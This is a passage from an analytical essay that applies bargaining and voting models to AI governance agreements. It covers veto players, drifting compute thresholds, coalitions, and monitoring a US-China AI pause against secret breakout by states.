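
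| Votes needed for a change | Interests of the two deciding governments differ | They vote differently |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 of 5 | 25% | 38% |
| 5 of 5 | 50% | 100% |

When three votes are enough, the middle government decides every time. It can always reverse its decision later, so it has no reason to protect the default and votes according to its current interest. If the agreement needs more votes, the outcome depends on governments that are further apart and care most about the default. Because they expect to disagree often, each becomes more stubborn than it would have been under an easier voting rule.

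The rule is also harder to change when the parties are more patient, the horizon is longer or the parties differ more widely. If the common shock is symmetric, very patient parties end up in complete gridlock when the two deciding parties are on opposite sides of the centre, each at least one standard deviation of the shock away from it.

People who worry that companies and governments will loosen AI rules might want an agreement that is easy to tighten and hard to loosen. Dziuda and Loeper found that such a clause can backfire. In their example, two of three voters can adopt one rule (call it the strict one), but all three must agree to leave it. The middle voter leans towards the lax rule on average. Under simple majority voting, the lax rule applies 69% of the time. The clause would reduce this to 55% if everyone voted according to their current interests. But the middle voter knows that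 it could not get out of the strict rule later, so it almost never agrees to adopt it, and the lax rule applies 99.96% of the time. The clause would do less damage if the middle voter usually wanted the strict rule.

*Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (2018) develops this analysis of voting rules. In its model, policymakers' votes are more polarized if a change needs wider consent, if the policy environment is more volatile, or if they expect future policymakers to be further apart. Their votes also work against any bias built into the voting rule, as in the example with three voters. Loeper and Dziuda (2014), who circulated an earlier version as *Voting Rules in a Changing Environment*, trace the problem to the effect of the rule in force on whose vote is decisive later. While the strict rule applies, removing it requires the cautious party's consent, so a vote for the strict rule also gives that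 party a veto.

The 2010 paper gives one reason why frequent change makes matters worse. A party that expects present conditions to last can vote for what it wants now, because it will probably want the same thing next period. If there is a 90% chance that conditions stay the same, its threshold is a tenth of what it would be if they were certain to change. But large shocks can have the opposite effect. In the example with two governments and b = 0.25, doubling the range of s would reduce disagreement from 38% to about 14%, because more shocks would be big enough to push both governments the same way.

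### How a frozen rule drifts

In these models, a rule that nobody changes has the same effect forever, whereas the effect of a fixed threshold for computing power drifts as training methods improve. Suppose an agreement covers every AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations), and the computing power needed to reach any given capability falls by two-thirds each year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations when the parties sign would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two, and 4 × 10²³ after five.

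The threefold rate is an assumption, and the right rate may differ between capabilities. The table shows how long a capability would take to fall outside the agreement at several rates.

| Computing power the capability needs at signing | Need halves each year | Need falls threefold each year | Need falls tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the threshold | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |
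| 100 times the threshold | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2 years |

At the threefold rate, the parties would have to lower the threshold to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years to restore the coverage they started with. The permissive government can block this by refusing to agree. It may refuse because it prefers the weaker coverage. Or it may be worried enough by a recent accident to want the lower threshold this year, but refuse because it expects to be unable to raise the threshold again later.

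The cautious government is worse off than in Dziuda and Loeper's model, where a veto lets it keep the strict rule once that rule is in force. Here its veto only preserves a numerical threshold, which gives less protection each year. The cautious government may foresee this and ask for a very low threshold at the start, but that gives the permissive government more reason to refuse the agreement.

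A fixed threshold can also become too strict in some ways. If developers use more computing power each year for ordinary products, the agreement will cover many models that nobody was worried about, while smaller models with dangerous abilities fall outside it. Both governments might then want a new rule, and they could exempt ordinary products in exchange for tighter limits on efficient models.

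A formula can reduce how often the parties have to vote. Dziuda and Loeper point out that Sweden and France tie pension benefits and the retirement age to life expectancy, so these can adjust without a new political bargain. An AI agreement could lower its threshold each year by a measure of training efficiency, much as Anthropic's use of effective compute was meant to keep its tests up to date. The parties would need to agree on the measure beforehand and might then argue about who calculates it.

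### When precedents help

Letting the last agreement set the default can also have good effects. In *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, Pei (2025) considers two players who divide one unit of a good every period. Each player can stay flexible or accept a small loss to commit to a demand of at least half. If one commits and the other stays flexible, the committed player gets what it demanded. If both commit to demands that add up to more than one unit, they lose that period's good in a conflict. If both stay flexible, they divide the good as they did in the last period without a conflict.

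Pei first considers a default that does not depend on what the players do. In that case, no player ever commits to demanding less than the whole good, and their combined payoff is at most 1. They could do better with an even split, because the first half of the good is worth more to each player than the second. For example, if the value of a share is its square root, two halves are worth about 1.41 in total.

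When precedents set the default, the players can do almost as well as they would by always splitting evenly. A player that stays flexible saves the cost of committing, but if the other player demands everything, the flexible player gets nothing now and sets a precedent that leaves it with nothing later. If it had committed to half instead, both players would lose that period's good, but the even split would remain the default. With square-root payoffs, a discount factor of 0.99 and a commitment cost of 0.01, Pei's formulas imply that each player demands exactly half about 98% of the time.

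The theorem covers any starting division that gives both players something. As the players become very patient and the cost of committing becomes very small, there are equilibria in which they split the good evenly in almost all periods. In the same limit, these equilibria are renegotiation-proof, because whatever the default is, the players would gain almost nothing by agreeing to behave differently. Pei does not prove that the players will end up in one of these equilibria, and for some defaults the same game also has equilibria with much worse outcomes.

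This is compatible with Dziuda and Loeper's finding that a fixed default usually raises total welfare, although the two results seem to conflict. In Pei's model, the good is worth the same in every period and an even split is always best, so a default that is hard to move does no harm. Dziuda and Loeper's parties need to change the rule as circumstances change. It may therefore make sense for an AI agreement to treat the two kinds of terms differently. Precedent could work well for dividing inspection costs, since a fair share this year will probably be fair next year, but it would work badly for a compute threshold, which needs to change with circumstances.

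### How well the model fits AI agreements

The model does not fit a company pledge, because the company needs nobody else's consent to change it. The company can follow its current interest each time, like the middle government in the five-party example. You would expect such pledges to drift by revision, and Anthropic's frequent revisions in 2026 at least show that a pledge is not gridlocked. A weaker form of the bias could still exist if customers and the press punish a company more for loosening a pledge than for never making one, because the company may then hesitate to promise much in the first place.

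Laws fit better, since most stay in force until they are repealed. Even if every chamber of a legislature votes by simple majority, a second chamber, a presidential veto or a constitutional court can require several parties with different interests to agree. Dziuda and Loeper argue that these checks cause more inertia than people usually assume. But gridlock is far from certain, and the European Union has already delayed some of its AI rules.

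A bigger difficulty is that circumstances in the model vary around a fixed average, as they do over a business cycle. AI capabilities mostly grow, so a government that refuses a strict rule today cannot assume that earlier conditions will return. The effect on the parties' votes depends on whether the trend makes their preferences more or less similar.

Suppose growing capabilities raise the value of the strict rule so much that both governments are sure to want it from next year on. The next default will then not matter, and both can vote according to their current interests. If they expect their interests to diverge instead, they will disagree more even before that happens. With b = 0.15 and δ = 0.9, two governments would normally disagree about 18% of the time. But if both know that b will rise to 0.35 next year and stay there, they know that complete gridlock will follow and today's rule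 will last forever. Each therefore votes for its favourite rule today whatever the news, although their interests currently differ only 15% of the time. Someone designing an agreement should ask the parties what they expect to disagree about after the next generation of models, because even parties with similar interests today may refuse to change anything if they expect to diverge.

Dziuda and Loeper come closest to this situation when they allow conditions to last for several periods. Patient parties are then more biased if they expect later conditions to last, since a bad default could hurt them for years. But every new set of conditions still comes from the same distribution, so this version has no trend either.

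The model also leaves out payments between the parties and has only two possible rules. Dziuda and Loeper expect their main results to hold with more options, as long as the parties have conflicting interests and cannot compensate each other. In an AI agreement, a cautious government might be able to offer access to chips or research in return for a vote.

For agreements between states, the model's most important assumption is that neither government can leave. If the permissive government could leave without penalty, it would risk nothing by accepting the strict rule after an accident. In the example with b = 0.25, disagreement would fall from 38% back to 25%. But the strict rule would then last only as long as the permissive government wanted it, and the cautious government's veto would be worthless.

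## Working out who can change the rules later

The governments in Dziuda and Loeper's model block changes because they expect their preferences to shift. But an agreement can also become worse for a party when nobody's preferences change, because a revision may transfer benefits from that party to another or change who decides next time.

The risk is smallest when the parties disagree only about how strict a single rule should be and any majority can change it. *A Dynamic Theory of Collective Goods Programs* (Baron, 1996) showed that policy then moves toward what the median member wants. If three states want companies to test their models every month, every three months and every six months respectively, the middle state and one of the others will support a proposal that brings the interval closer to three months.

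A stable agreement is harder to find when the parties are dividing something. Suppose three states share a capped quota of computing power for training AI models. Any two of them can change the division, and each round one state is chosen at random to make a proposal. Kalandrakis (2004), in *A Three-Player Dynamic Majoritarian Bargaining Game*, found an equilibrium of such a game in which whoever proposes takes everything. If state A holds the whole quota, B can propose to take it all, and C has no reason to object because it gets nothing either way. Baron and Bowen (2013), in *Dynamic Coalitions*, call this a rotating dictatorship. Each state gets a third of the quota on average but cannot plan more than a round ahead.

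### How a veto turns into control

Nunnari (2018), in *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power*, changes only the voting rule, so that a proposal now needs the vote of one particular party as well as a majority. Suppose state A has this veto and states B and C do not. Each of the three is equally likely to make the next proposal, which passes if A and at least one other state vote for it. Otherwise the last division stays in force.

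Suppose each state starts with a third of the quota and cares only about the current round. If A proposes first, it can offer B the third that B already has, give C nothing and keep two thirds. If B proposes first, it has to leave A with a third, but it can take C's share. Whoever proposes, one of the states without a veto ends the round with nothing. That state has nothing to lose and will vote for anything, so A takes the whole quota the next time it proposes. A proposes in one round out of three, so this takes three more rounds on average, or four in total. A has a 70% chance of getting the whole quota within four rounds and a 97% chance within ten.

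States that care about the future demand more for their votes. C may have nothing today, but it will sometimes get to propose, and it can then take everything that A doesn't hold. Increasing A's share leaves less for C to take later, so C wants compensation before it votes for the increase.

To see how much, suppose B holds a share R of the quota, C holds nothing and A holds the rest. Let W be the value of each unit of R to the state that holds it, counting both current use and the future. Let L be the value of each unit of R, at the start of a round, to the state that holds nothing. C proposes a third of the time and takes R for itself. In the other two thirds of cases it ends up no better off than if it had waited a round, which is worth δL, where δ is the discount factor. So

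L = W/3 + 2δL/3, which gives L = W/(3 − 2δ).

C accepts a share x from A if xW is at least δLR. The smallest share it will accept is therefore

x = δR/(3 − 2δ).

This is less than R whenever δ is below 1. A can always make a proposal that C will accept and that leaves A with more than before. B and C can take the remainder from each other between A's proposals, but they never get anything back from A.

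The table starts from a division in which A holds a third of the quota and one other state holds the remaining two thirds.

| Discount factor | Part of the others' quota that survives each proposal by A | Average number of rounds until A holds at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 6 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 9 |
| 0.9 | 75% | 21 |
| 0.99 | 97% | 192 |

Patience slows the capture a great deal but never reverses it. If the states are at all patient, A's share gets arbitrarily close to 100% but never reaches it.

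The discount factor applies to one round, so it depends on how often the states meet. With annual rounds and a factor of 0.9, A needs 21 years on average to reach 90%. If the same states revised the quota every month, each round would matter less to A, but the others would also lose less in it, and A would need about 18 years. Less frequent meetings would therefore do little to protect B and C.

Early on, A may even vote to reduce its own share. Suppose the current division is 40% for A, 40% for B and 20% for C, with a discount factor of 0.9. If B proposes 75% for itself, 25% for A and nothing for C, A will accept. A loses 15 percentage points now, but it can later win C's vote by offering a smaller share. The next two times A proposes, its own share rises to 44% and then to 58%. A concession by a veto player is therefore poor evidence that the veto is harmless.

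B and C can still lose most of their combined share of the quota if the states settle the division once and for all. Nunnari models a version where they bargain until they reach a single permanent agreement, with the old division applying in the meantime. Starting from equal shares and a discount factor of 0.9, A ends up with 87% of the quota if it makes the first proposal and 73% if another state does. Patience helps A because it can wait for a better deal. A also needs only one of the other two states to agree, so B and C undercut each other.

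### Taking away the right to propose

A can use its veto to refuse a loss, but it can gain only by making proposals. If A never proposes, it keeps the share it started with, while B and C take the rest from each other.

Reducing A's right to propose is much less effective than removing it. If A made one proposal in ten instead of one in three, the same calculation at a discount factor of 0.9 gives about 90 rounds before A holds 90%, instead of 21. A takes longer partly because it proposes less often, and partly because C demands more for its vote when it is more likely to propose soon itself. But A still ends up with nearly everything.

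Adding more veto players doesn't protect the other members either. Nunnari examines larger committees in which only veto players can propose and the other members each hold either nothing or an equal share. The veto players take the whole quota within three rounds and share it among themselves, even if a change needs the votes of up to two thirds of the other members. If every member had a veto, a fixed quota would keep its original division, because any change would make somebody worse off.

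Whoever makes the proposals can also become too powerful. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies a committee in which a chair makes every proposal and the members vote. Only the outcome after the last round counts. Suppose three states each hold a third of a quota, and the chair wants all of it. In the last round, the chair needs only two votes, so it can take the third state's share. With two rounds left, it can take two states' shares, and with three rounds left, it can take all three. The states foresee this, but in every round two of them expect to do slightly worse by refusing.

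A chair can steer the outcome only if no state has a veto. The chair also needs a deadline, because it has much less power if members can reopen the question indefinitely. International summits have both a closing date and a host that controls the draft. The host may therefore have more influence over the text than its single vote gives it, although states that dislike the result can usually decline to sign.

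### What happened in the laboratory

Nunnari tested his model on 96 students at the University of California San Diego in 2012 and 2013. They played in committees of three, one of whom had a veto, and divided 60 tokens worth $2 in each round. The computer drew a starting division at random. Each member entered a proposal, the computer picked one, and the committee voted between it and the previous division. A die roll decided whether the game continued. The chance of continuing was 50% in 320 committees and 75% in 160, which gives players the same incentives as discount factors of 0.5 and 0.75.

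The veto players' shares rose over time, but more slowly in the patient committees. Once a veto player had at least 40 tokens, they still had at least 40 in the next round about 97% of the time. Veto players were also less greedy when the game was likely to last. On average, they proposed to increase their own share by 8.3 tokens in patient committees and by 12.7 in impatient ones.

But fair divisions, which gave everyone at least 15 tokens, lasted much longer than the theory predicts. They should have collapsed as soon as anyone proposed a change, yet they survived from one round to the next 80% of the time in patient committees and 55% of the time in impatient ones. Divisions that mostly benefited the two players without a veto survived 67% of the time in patient committees and 29% of the time in impatient ones.

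One possible explanation is that the players expected fair divisions to last. Nunnari shows that this expectation can sustain some divisions if the discount factor is above about 0.68. At 0.9, equal thirds can last forever, because each state without a veto believes that any change will start the slide toward A. Such a state would need about 102% of the quota to accept that risk, which nobody can offer. These equilibria are fragile, though, because even a slight departure from the protected division starts the slide.

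These equilibria can't explain the students' behaviour, either. None exists at a discount factor of 0.5, and at 0.75, the ones Nunnari constructs leave the veto player with less than about 12% of the tokens. A sense of fairness might explain the behaviour better, although the students were more likely to vote for proposals that gave them more. The games lasted only two or four rounds on average. They support the prediction that a veto player gains over time, but they provide little evidence about whether it would eventually take everything from governments that knew each other well.

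### Coalitions that stay together

Baron and Bowen use the same rules as Kalandrakis, with no veto, and find a much more stable equilibrium. The first state to propose picks a partner at random, and the two split the quota equally. The two partners then vote against every change, so the third state gets nothing for the rest of the game.

A member of the coalition could take almost the whole quota when it next proposes, by offering the excluded state a little. It would gain about half a quota in that round, but the coalition would end, and whoever proposed next would pick a new partner at random. The member could then expect only a third of the quota per round instead of half, so it loses δ/(6(1 − δ)) quotas in total, where δ is the discount factor. If δ is 0.9, the loss is 1.5 quotas and the coalition holds. The coalition fails if δ is below 0.75.

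The split has to be equal. If A had 60% and B had 40%, B could wait for its turn to propose and offer C the same 40%, keeping 60% for itself.

The outcome also depends on what states do when they are indifferent. C can offer B half of the quota to change partners, but B already has half. The coalition lasts if B stays loyal, but if states vote for a new proposal whenever they are indifferent, this coalition is impossible and a rotating dictatorship becomes an equilibrium. So you cannot predict from the written rules alone whether there will be lasting stability or constant upheaval. Baron and Bowen suggest that states could settle this by talking, since the proposer can explain why both partners would do best to stay.

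Larger groups need more patience. If m of an agreement's n members can change it, and m is less than n, the discount factor has to be above n(m − 1)/(m(n − 1)). This threshold is about 0.83 if three of five members can make a change and 0.93 if six of ten can.

The tie-breaking problem disappears if a new policy is more likely to go wrong than an old one. Baron and Bowen add a chance that the actual division differs from what the parties agreed. A partner then has a reason to prefer the existing coalition, and the state that formed it can keep somewhat more than half. But an accident in carrying out the policy can break up the coalition, and a new one then forms. A lasting coalition would make an AI agreement more predictable but not necessarily safer, because an excluded state would have little reason to stay within the cap.

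### Reforms that hand over control

So far, the same parties have had the same votes in every round. Some reforms also change who makes the next decision, and a party may refuse such a reform even if it likes the new policy. In the leading example of *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2012), an elite would prefer a constitutional monarchy to an absolute one. But a constitutional monarchy would put the middle class in charge, and the middle class would then introduce democracy, which the elite likes least. The elite therefore keeps the absolute monarchy.

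AI regulation could get stuck in the same way. Suppose developers test their models voluntarily, and the alternatives are independent audits or a licence that every large model needs before release. Developers like licensing least and audits best, perhaps because customers trust audited models more. The government likes licensing best and voluntary testing least. The payoffs per period are invented.

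| Rule in force | Who chooses the next rule | Value to developers | Value to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Developers | 2 | 0 |
| Audits | Government | 3 | 2 |
| Licensing | Government | 0 | 3 |

The developers and the government both prefer audits to voluntary testing, but once audits are in place, the government will move on to licensing. With a discount factor of 0.9, voluntary testing forever is worth 20 to the developers, while one period of audits followed by licensing is worth 3, so the developers refuse audits. If the government could commit to never moving on to licensing, audits would be worth 30 to the developers and 20 to the government, which gets nothing under voluntary testing.

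Nobody's preferences change in this example, unlike in the gridlock that Dziuda and Loeper describe. Outsiders could easily misread the refusal as opposition to audits. Only impatient developers, with a discount factor below one third, would accept audits under these terms, for instance because they urgently needed a government contract.

There are several ways out, all of which have costs:

- The government could guarantee that audits will stay in place for a while before it considers licensing. With these payoffs, the guarantee has to last at least 11 periods. A later government would be tempted to break it.
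- Developers could get a veto over the move to licensing. Audits would then last, but developers could also block licensing after an accident had shown that it was necessary.
- The government could commit to licensing only if the first audits find a serious danger. Developers would accept this if they thought the chance of such a finding was below about 37%. They would need to trust whoever judges the findings.

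Giving the audits to a body that has no say over licensing would also help, because accepting an auditor would then not mean accepting a new regulator. This only works if the government could not have imposed licensing anyway. In the example, the government lacks that power under voluntary testing, but most real legislatures have it.

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's general result is that patient parties judge a change by the rule that will finally last, not by the next one. As a result, the possibility of an outcome that neither side wants can make a compromise safe. Suppose licensing would transfer control to an independent agency that would then ban the training of large models, and that the government prefers audits to a ban. The government would then stop at audits, and the developers, knowing this, would accept them.

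### When members join and leave

A party can also influence later rules through membership. Gieczewski (2021), in *Policy Persistence and Drift in Organizations*, models organisations that people can freely join and leave, such as cities and trade unions. The current members choose a policy, which attracts some newcomers and drives away members who dislike it. The new membership then chooses the next policy. Gieczewski finds that this can take an organisation down a "slippery slope" until it reaches a policy its current members would not want to change even if they ignored the future.

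In a simple invented example, companies differ in how strict they want a shared safety standard to be, on a scale from 0 to 100. Many companies are near 0, and the number falls steadily to none at 100. A company joins if the standard is within 20 points of what it wants, and the median member sets the next standard.

If the standard starts at 60, the members are companies that want something between 40 and 80. More of them are at the lower end, so the median member chooses about 55. The strictest members then leave and some laxer companies join, which brings the next standard down to about 51. It reaches 40 after five rounds and 20 after twelve, then settles at about 16, even though no company has changed the standard it wants.

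The companies in this example ignore the future. Members who look ahead would resist a small change today because they know it will bring in voters who want another one. Gieczewski finds that patience slows the slide without changing where it ends, as with Nunnari's veto.

Departures can also affect how an organisation learns. *Experimentation in Endogenous Organizations* studies a group deciding when to stop a risky experiment. Bad results make every member more pessimistic, but they also lead the most cautious members to leave. If the departures have a larger effect than the pessimism, the organisation continues for too long, and it may never stop even as the evidence against the experiment mounts. An AI company could have this problem if the employees most worried about a line of research resign, because nobody left inside would argue for ending it. Control by shareholders who own all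 of the future returns can help, because they also bear the later losses. But they would not bear the losses that an AI accident causes everyone else.

The standard can also become stricter over time if the companies that want lax rules leave and the remaining members tighten it. It would then look better on paper but cover fewer of the companies that most need it.

### Vetoes and exits in AI agreements

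The clearest examples of a veto come from outside AI. Nunnari mentions the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the United States in the International Monetary Fund, where weighted voting gives it a veto in practice. An AI treaty that relied on the Security Council for enforcement would give both the United States and China the right to propose and a veto over enforcement.

The European Union divides these powers differently. The Commission proposes changes to laws such as the AI Act, and the European Parliament can block them. Nunnari's result for a veto player that cannot propose suggests that Parliament is well placed to defend existing rules but less able to obtain new ones. The comparison is rough because Parliament can also amend the Commission's proposals.

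A company can usually revise its own pledge without anyone else's consent. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust may still influence revisions because it has a say in choosing the board that votes on them.

A state can also have a veto that isn't written into the agreement. A worldwide cap on computing power would achieve little without the state that hosts most of the data centres, so the others would need its consent under any voting rule.

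The parties to an AI agreement may not be dividing a fixed resource. They can divide compute quotas, inspection costs and access to advanced chips, but not protection from a dangerous model, because one party cannot take another's share of it. Nunnari acknowledges that committee members often have partly shared interests, which his model leaves out. A veto player that wants the others to respect a cap has a strong reason to leave them some quota, since they could gain a lot by cheating if they had none.

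The biggest difference is that states can leave. In Nunnari's model, C stays even when it has nothing. Suppose instead that B and C could each do as well outside the agreement as they would with 15% of the quota inside it. If A needs both to stay, it can take at most 70%.

The right to leave may be worth more to the veto player than the veto. A veto protects the share a state already has, while a threat to leave can secure as much as the state could get alone, which may grow quickly if it is gaining ground in AI. Suppose A holds a third of the quota. If going it alone is worth as much to A as 20% of the quota, its threat to leave isn't credible, and the veto protects its share. If new chips or better algorithms raise that value to 50%, A can demand half of the quota without using its veto.

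The others may be unable to meet A's demand. If B and C could each get the equivalent of 30% by leaving, the three states would together demand 110% of the quota. The agreement would survive only if membership had some further benefit, such as avoiding a dangerous race. A small state that depends on imported chips would get very little by leaving, so it has no comparable threat and needs protection in the voting rules far more than A does. If inspections are weak, A can exceed its quota in secret instead of leaving, and so remain a member and keep its veto.

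## Checking whether a secret breach can be answered in time

If a member exceeds its quota in secret, the others may find out too late to respond. The response window is the time a compliant party has to detect a secret advance and act before it loses its position. A breakout is a secret advance that the others do not answer in time.

The repeated-game test relied on B being able to punish A whenever B noticed the breach. This may not hold for a pause in AI development, because a country that gets far enough ahead may be impossible to punish. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two countries and finds that the window for responding to a breach can shrink even while both keep their promises.

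### The pause that Plan A proposes

Gan's test case is Plan A, a scenario in *AI 2040*, which the forecasters at AI Futures Project published in July 2026. *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. The two countries pause in 2035, when AI systems match top human experts, and restart in 2040.

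Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, describes an agreement between two governments that don't trust each other, so it has to work even if both try to cheat. The governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and only a few factories can make. They would also track down existing chips and move them to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. The planners estimate that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. A country that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them.

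These estimates are uncertain. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that many members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects, and that they still have "substantial uncertainty" about their modelling.

### How long a follower needs to catch up

Suppose the leader stops and the follower, six months behind, continues in secret. The follower's own research adds a certain amount of progress each month. It also picks up ideas and methods from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, so it slows as the follower gets closer.

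Let G be the gap when the leader stops, a the follower's own progress per month, and f the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If these stay constant, the follower catches up after

(1/f) × ln(1 + fG/a) months.

For example, if the gap starts at 1, with a = 0.034 and f = 0.133, the follower at first gains 0.167 a month. At that rate it would close the gap in six months, but its gain slows to about 0.10 a month at the halfway point and 0.034 by the end, so it needs about 12 months.

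Gan takes the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the Plan A team's work and calculates how much diffusion would make them consistent. In the full model, where research speeds up as AI improves, diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured this share directly.

The leader could therefore pause alone for up to 12 months without losing its lead. In Gan's scenario, this reduces the chance of a catastrophe from 80% to 29%, almost as much as a 12-month pause by both countries (27%). But a mutual pause can last longer, and after 24 months the chance falls to 7% because both countries continue their safety research. These figures assume that the first country to finish developing top-level AI can end the danger from the other's programme. If it can't, a 24-month mutual pause still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

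But a longer pause also lets a cheating follower catch up faster. Gan assumes that each country keeps installing chips, doubling its computing power every six months. Research has diminishing returns to computing power, so research capacity doubles only once a year. A follower that starts cheating two years into the pause has four times the research capacity it had at the start, but the gap it must close is the same, so it catches up in 5.74 months instead of 12.

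In Powell's model of war, the declining state fears the shift in power. During the pause, the visible lead stays the same but the time needed to catch up shrinks, so a government that watches only the lead will miss the danger. A promise to find and answer any breach within ten months would be good enough on the first day. A year later, catch-up takes only 8.61 months, so a response that takes ten would come too late.

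### What each country can gain or lose

Gan then asks whether the two countries would agree to a pause and keep to it. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

To get these payoffs, Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and full control over the outcome is worth another 4. The countries share control equally unless one of them breaks out. A catastrophe, which destroys everything, has a probability of 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. With the letters from the repeated game, plus S for a country that waits while its rival advances, the payoffs are

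- cooperation: C = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- breakout: T = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2
- race: R = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0
- waiting: S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries advance. Monitoring adds five steps.

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. The follower can accept it or refuse, and refusal means a race.
2. If the follower accepts, both countries pay for the monitoring in advance.
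3. Each country secretly chooses whether to pause or advance.
4. If only one advances, the monitoring may expose it before the response window closes.
5. If that happens, the other country can restart its own programme or keep waiting.

Restarting gives the other country 1.0 and waiting gives it 0.6, so the threat to restart is credible.

However, this holds only if the race is not too dangerous. Restarting recovers half of the control, which is worth 2, or 1.2 after allowing for the 40% risk of catastrophe. It also lowers the country's payoff by 0.6 compared with waiting, and the extra risk to survival lowers it by another 0.2. If the risk in a race were 80%, the recovered control would be worth only 0.4, so the country would rather keep waiting, and its rival would know that. In the repeated game, a more dangerous race made the agreement easier to keep, but that calculation assumed that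 countries would carry out the punishment.

### How much monitoring deters, and how much is affordable

Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of findings per month that it would produce about an ongoing breach. If the response window is w months long, a breach stays hidden for all of it with probability e^(−mw). A cheat then gets T. If the monitoring exposes it in time, it gets R. Cheating does not pay if

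e^(−mw) × T + [1 − e^(−mw)] × R ≤ C,

which rearranges to

m ≥ (1/w) × ln[(T − R)/(C − R)].

With the baseline payoffs, the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. The initial window is 12 months, so the countries need at least 0.383/12 = 0.032 findings a month.

Monitoring also has to be cheap enough for both countries to accept. Gan sets the cost to each country at 27m. A country that refuses gets R, so it accepts only if C − 27m ≥ R, or

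m ≤ (C − R)/27 = 1.5/27 = 0.056.

An agreement is possible at the start because the monitoring needed to deter cheating, 0.032, is less than the most that cooperation can justify, 0.056. The monitoring needed rises as the window shrinks, and it reaches that limit when the window is 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months long, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth.

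### Why a deterred country could still succeed

At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheats has only a 32% chance of being caught in time, so a breakout would succeed 68% of the time. The country still gains nothing by cheating, because its expected payoff is 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, which it can get for certain by pausing. The 32% is (T − C)/(T − R), the same ratio that limited how long a breach could stay hidden in the repeated game.

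The monitoring therefore deters cheating but does not make it difficult. A government that also wants to keep the chance of a successful breakout below 10% would need 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country will accept. Even the highest rate they will accept leaves a 51% chance of success at the start. A government also has little protection if it has misjudged how much its rival wants control. If a breakout were worth 4 to the rival instead of 3.2, deterrence would need 0.058 findings a month from the first day, and no agreement would be possible.

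Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium after the countries have paid for monitoring. If the leader expects the follower to cheat, advancing too guarantees it a payoff of 1.0, while pausing brings that much only if the cheating is found in time. At the minimum level of monitoring, pausing while the follower cheats is worth only about 0.73.

Monitoring has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Each country will pause only if it is sure enough that the other will too, and how sure it has to be depends on how much they spend.

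| Findings per month, at the start of the pause | How sure a country must be that the other will pause | Value of cooperation after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.032 (minimum) | 100% | 1.64 |
| 0.040 | 64% | 1.42 |
| 0.056 (maximum) | 36% | 1.00 |

In Gan's equilibrium, the countries choose the minimum because it is cheapest. But at that level, any doubt about the other side is enough to make a country cheat, so two governments that distrust each other would be wise to pay for more.

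### How long the agreement can last

The next table shows the baseline over the course of the pause. A race is worth 1.0, so the agreement needs to be worth at least 1.0 after the countries pay for monitoring.

| Months since the pause began | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of cooperation after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
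| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Cooperation can be sustained through month 18.9. At month 24 the countries could still deter each other, but both would rather race than do what deterrence requires. Small changes to the assumptions shift the 18.9-month limit a lot.

| Change to the baseline | Last month when cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
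| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The compliant country needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The compliant country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

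Matched safety research helps because it makes a kept agreement safer without changing the other outcomes. Gan's simulations suggest that it would cut the remaining risk in a 36-month mutual pause by about a third. Applying that cut to the 10% risk in the game raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and more monitoring worthwhile, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. Checking the safety research adds to the cost of monitoring, but the agreement still lasts longer than in the baseline unless that cost rises by more than 27%.

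An agreement is harder to keep when the countries are similar. A follower with the leader's computing power and no need for diffusion could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the countries are level, any secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead, so an agreement is possible only if a small lead is harmless. Gan finds that two equal countries could cooperate until month 12.4 if gaining a decisive lead took 12 months of full-speed progress, but could not cooperate at all if it took six months.

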